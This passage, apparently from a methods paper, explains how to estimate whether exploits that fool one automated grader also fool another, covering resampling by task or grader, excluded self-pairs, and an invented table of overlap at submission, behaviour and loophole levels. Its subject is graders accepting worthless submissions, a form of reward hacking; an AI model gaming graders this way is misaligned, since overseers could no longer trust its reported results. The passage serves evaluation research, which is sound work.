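For example, suppose researchers study eight tasks with two graders each, and for each task they test 1,000 exploits of the first grader on the second. The share that works on both graders is 60% on one task, 10% on another, 5% on two and zero on the other four, for an average of 10%. Pooling all 8,000 exploits and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9.3% to 10.7%. But if the researchers resample eight tasks with replacement, 34% of the samples will leave out the task with 60%, and those samples will average around 3%. The data are consistent with graders that rarely share exploits,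 apart from one task where something went badly wrong.

When one task has many graders, the researcher should draw graders rather than pairs of graders. Twenty graders make 190 pairs, but each grader appears in 19 of them, so one unusual grader can affect many results. Drawing with repeats can also pair a grader with itself, which happens in 5% of pairs when there are 20 graders. The researcher should leave these pairs out, because their overlap is 100% and they would raise an average overlap from 10% to 14.5%.

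The unit drawn may need to be larger than one grader. Ron and colleagues had each model write the program in three languages, and programs by the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, so it would be safer to draw models and keep all of each model's programs together. They also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. They acknowledge that repeating the runs would probably change the exact failure counts, and that the results may not hold for other specifications.

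A study of two graders for one task can describe those two very accurately, but it can't give an interval for graders in general, however many submissions it tests, because it has no wider set of graders to draw from.

### Reporting the result at every level

The matching level and the treatment of doubtful pairs can both change the result, so a study should publish the result for each reasonable combination. The next table does this for two graders, using invented figures. Its loophole rows use the six and five loopholes from above, plus three in the catalogue that neither grader has. The strict rule accepts only definite matches, the middle rule adds those with a weight of 0.5, and the lenient rule adds those with a weight of 0.1.

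| Level | Rule | Shared | Jaccard index | Shared items expected by chance | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Same submission | 9 | 9% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Behaviour | Strict | 5 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Behaviour | Middle | 6 | 67% | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Behaviour | Lenient | 7 | 88% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Loophole | Strict | 2 | 22% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Loophole | Middle | 3 | 38% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
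| Loophole | Lenient | 4 | 57% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The expected number rises under the lenient rules because each additional match merges two catalogue entries. The rows can instead show different distance thresholds if software groups the exploits, or different pass marks if the graders give scores.

On this pool, the two graders accept the same worthless submissions three times as often as expected by chance. A developer planning to use both can act on that result without deciding whether the doubtful loopholes match. Under every rule, the graders also share more behaviours than expected, although the counts are small.

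At the loophole level, the graders share fewer loopholes than expected under the strict rule and more under the other two. A single doubtful pair, the empty model file, decides the direction, and choosing the middle row as a compromise would hide that. If the researcher can still run both graders, that pair is worth testing first. If not, the researcher should report that the study can't determine whether the engineers made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Resolving the pair might not be enough, since even four shared loopholes would occur by chance 26% of the time.

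A change of sign between levels needs a different response. Both findings can be right, because different mistakes can let the same submission through, as in the customer-records case. Their average couldn't be used to answer either the question about voting or the one about engineers' mistakes.
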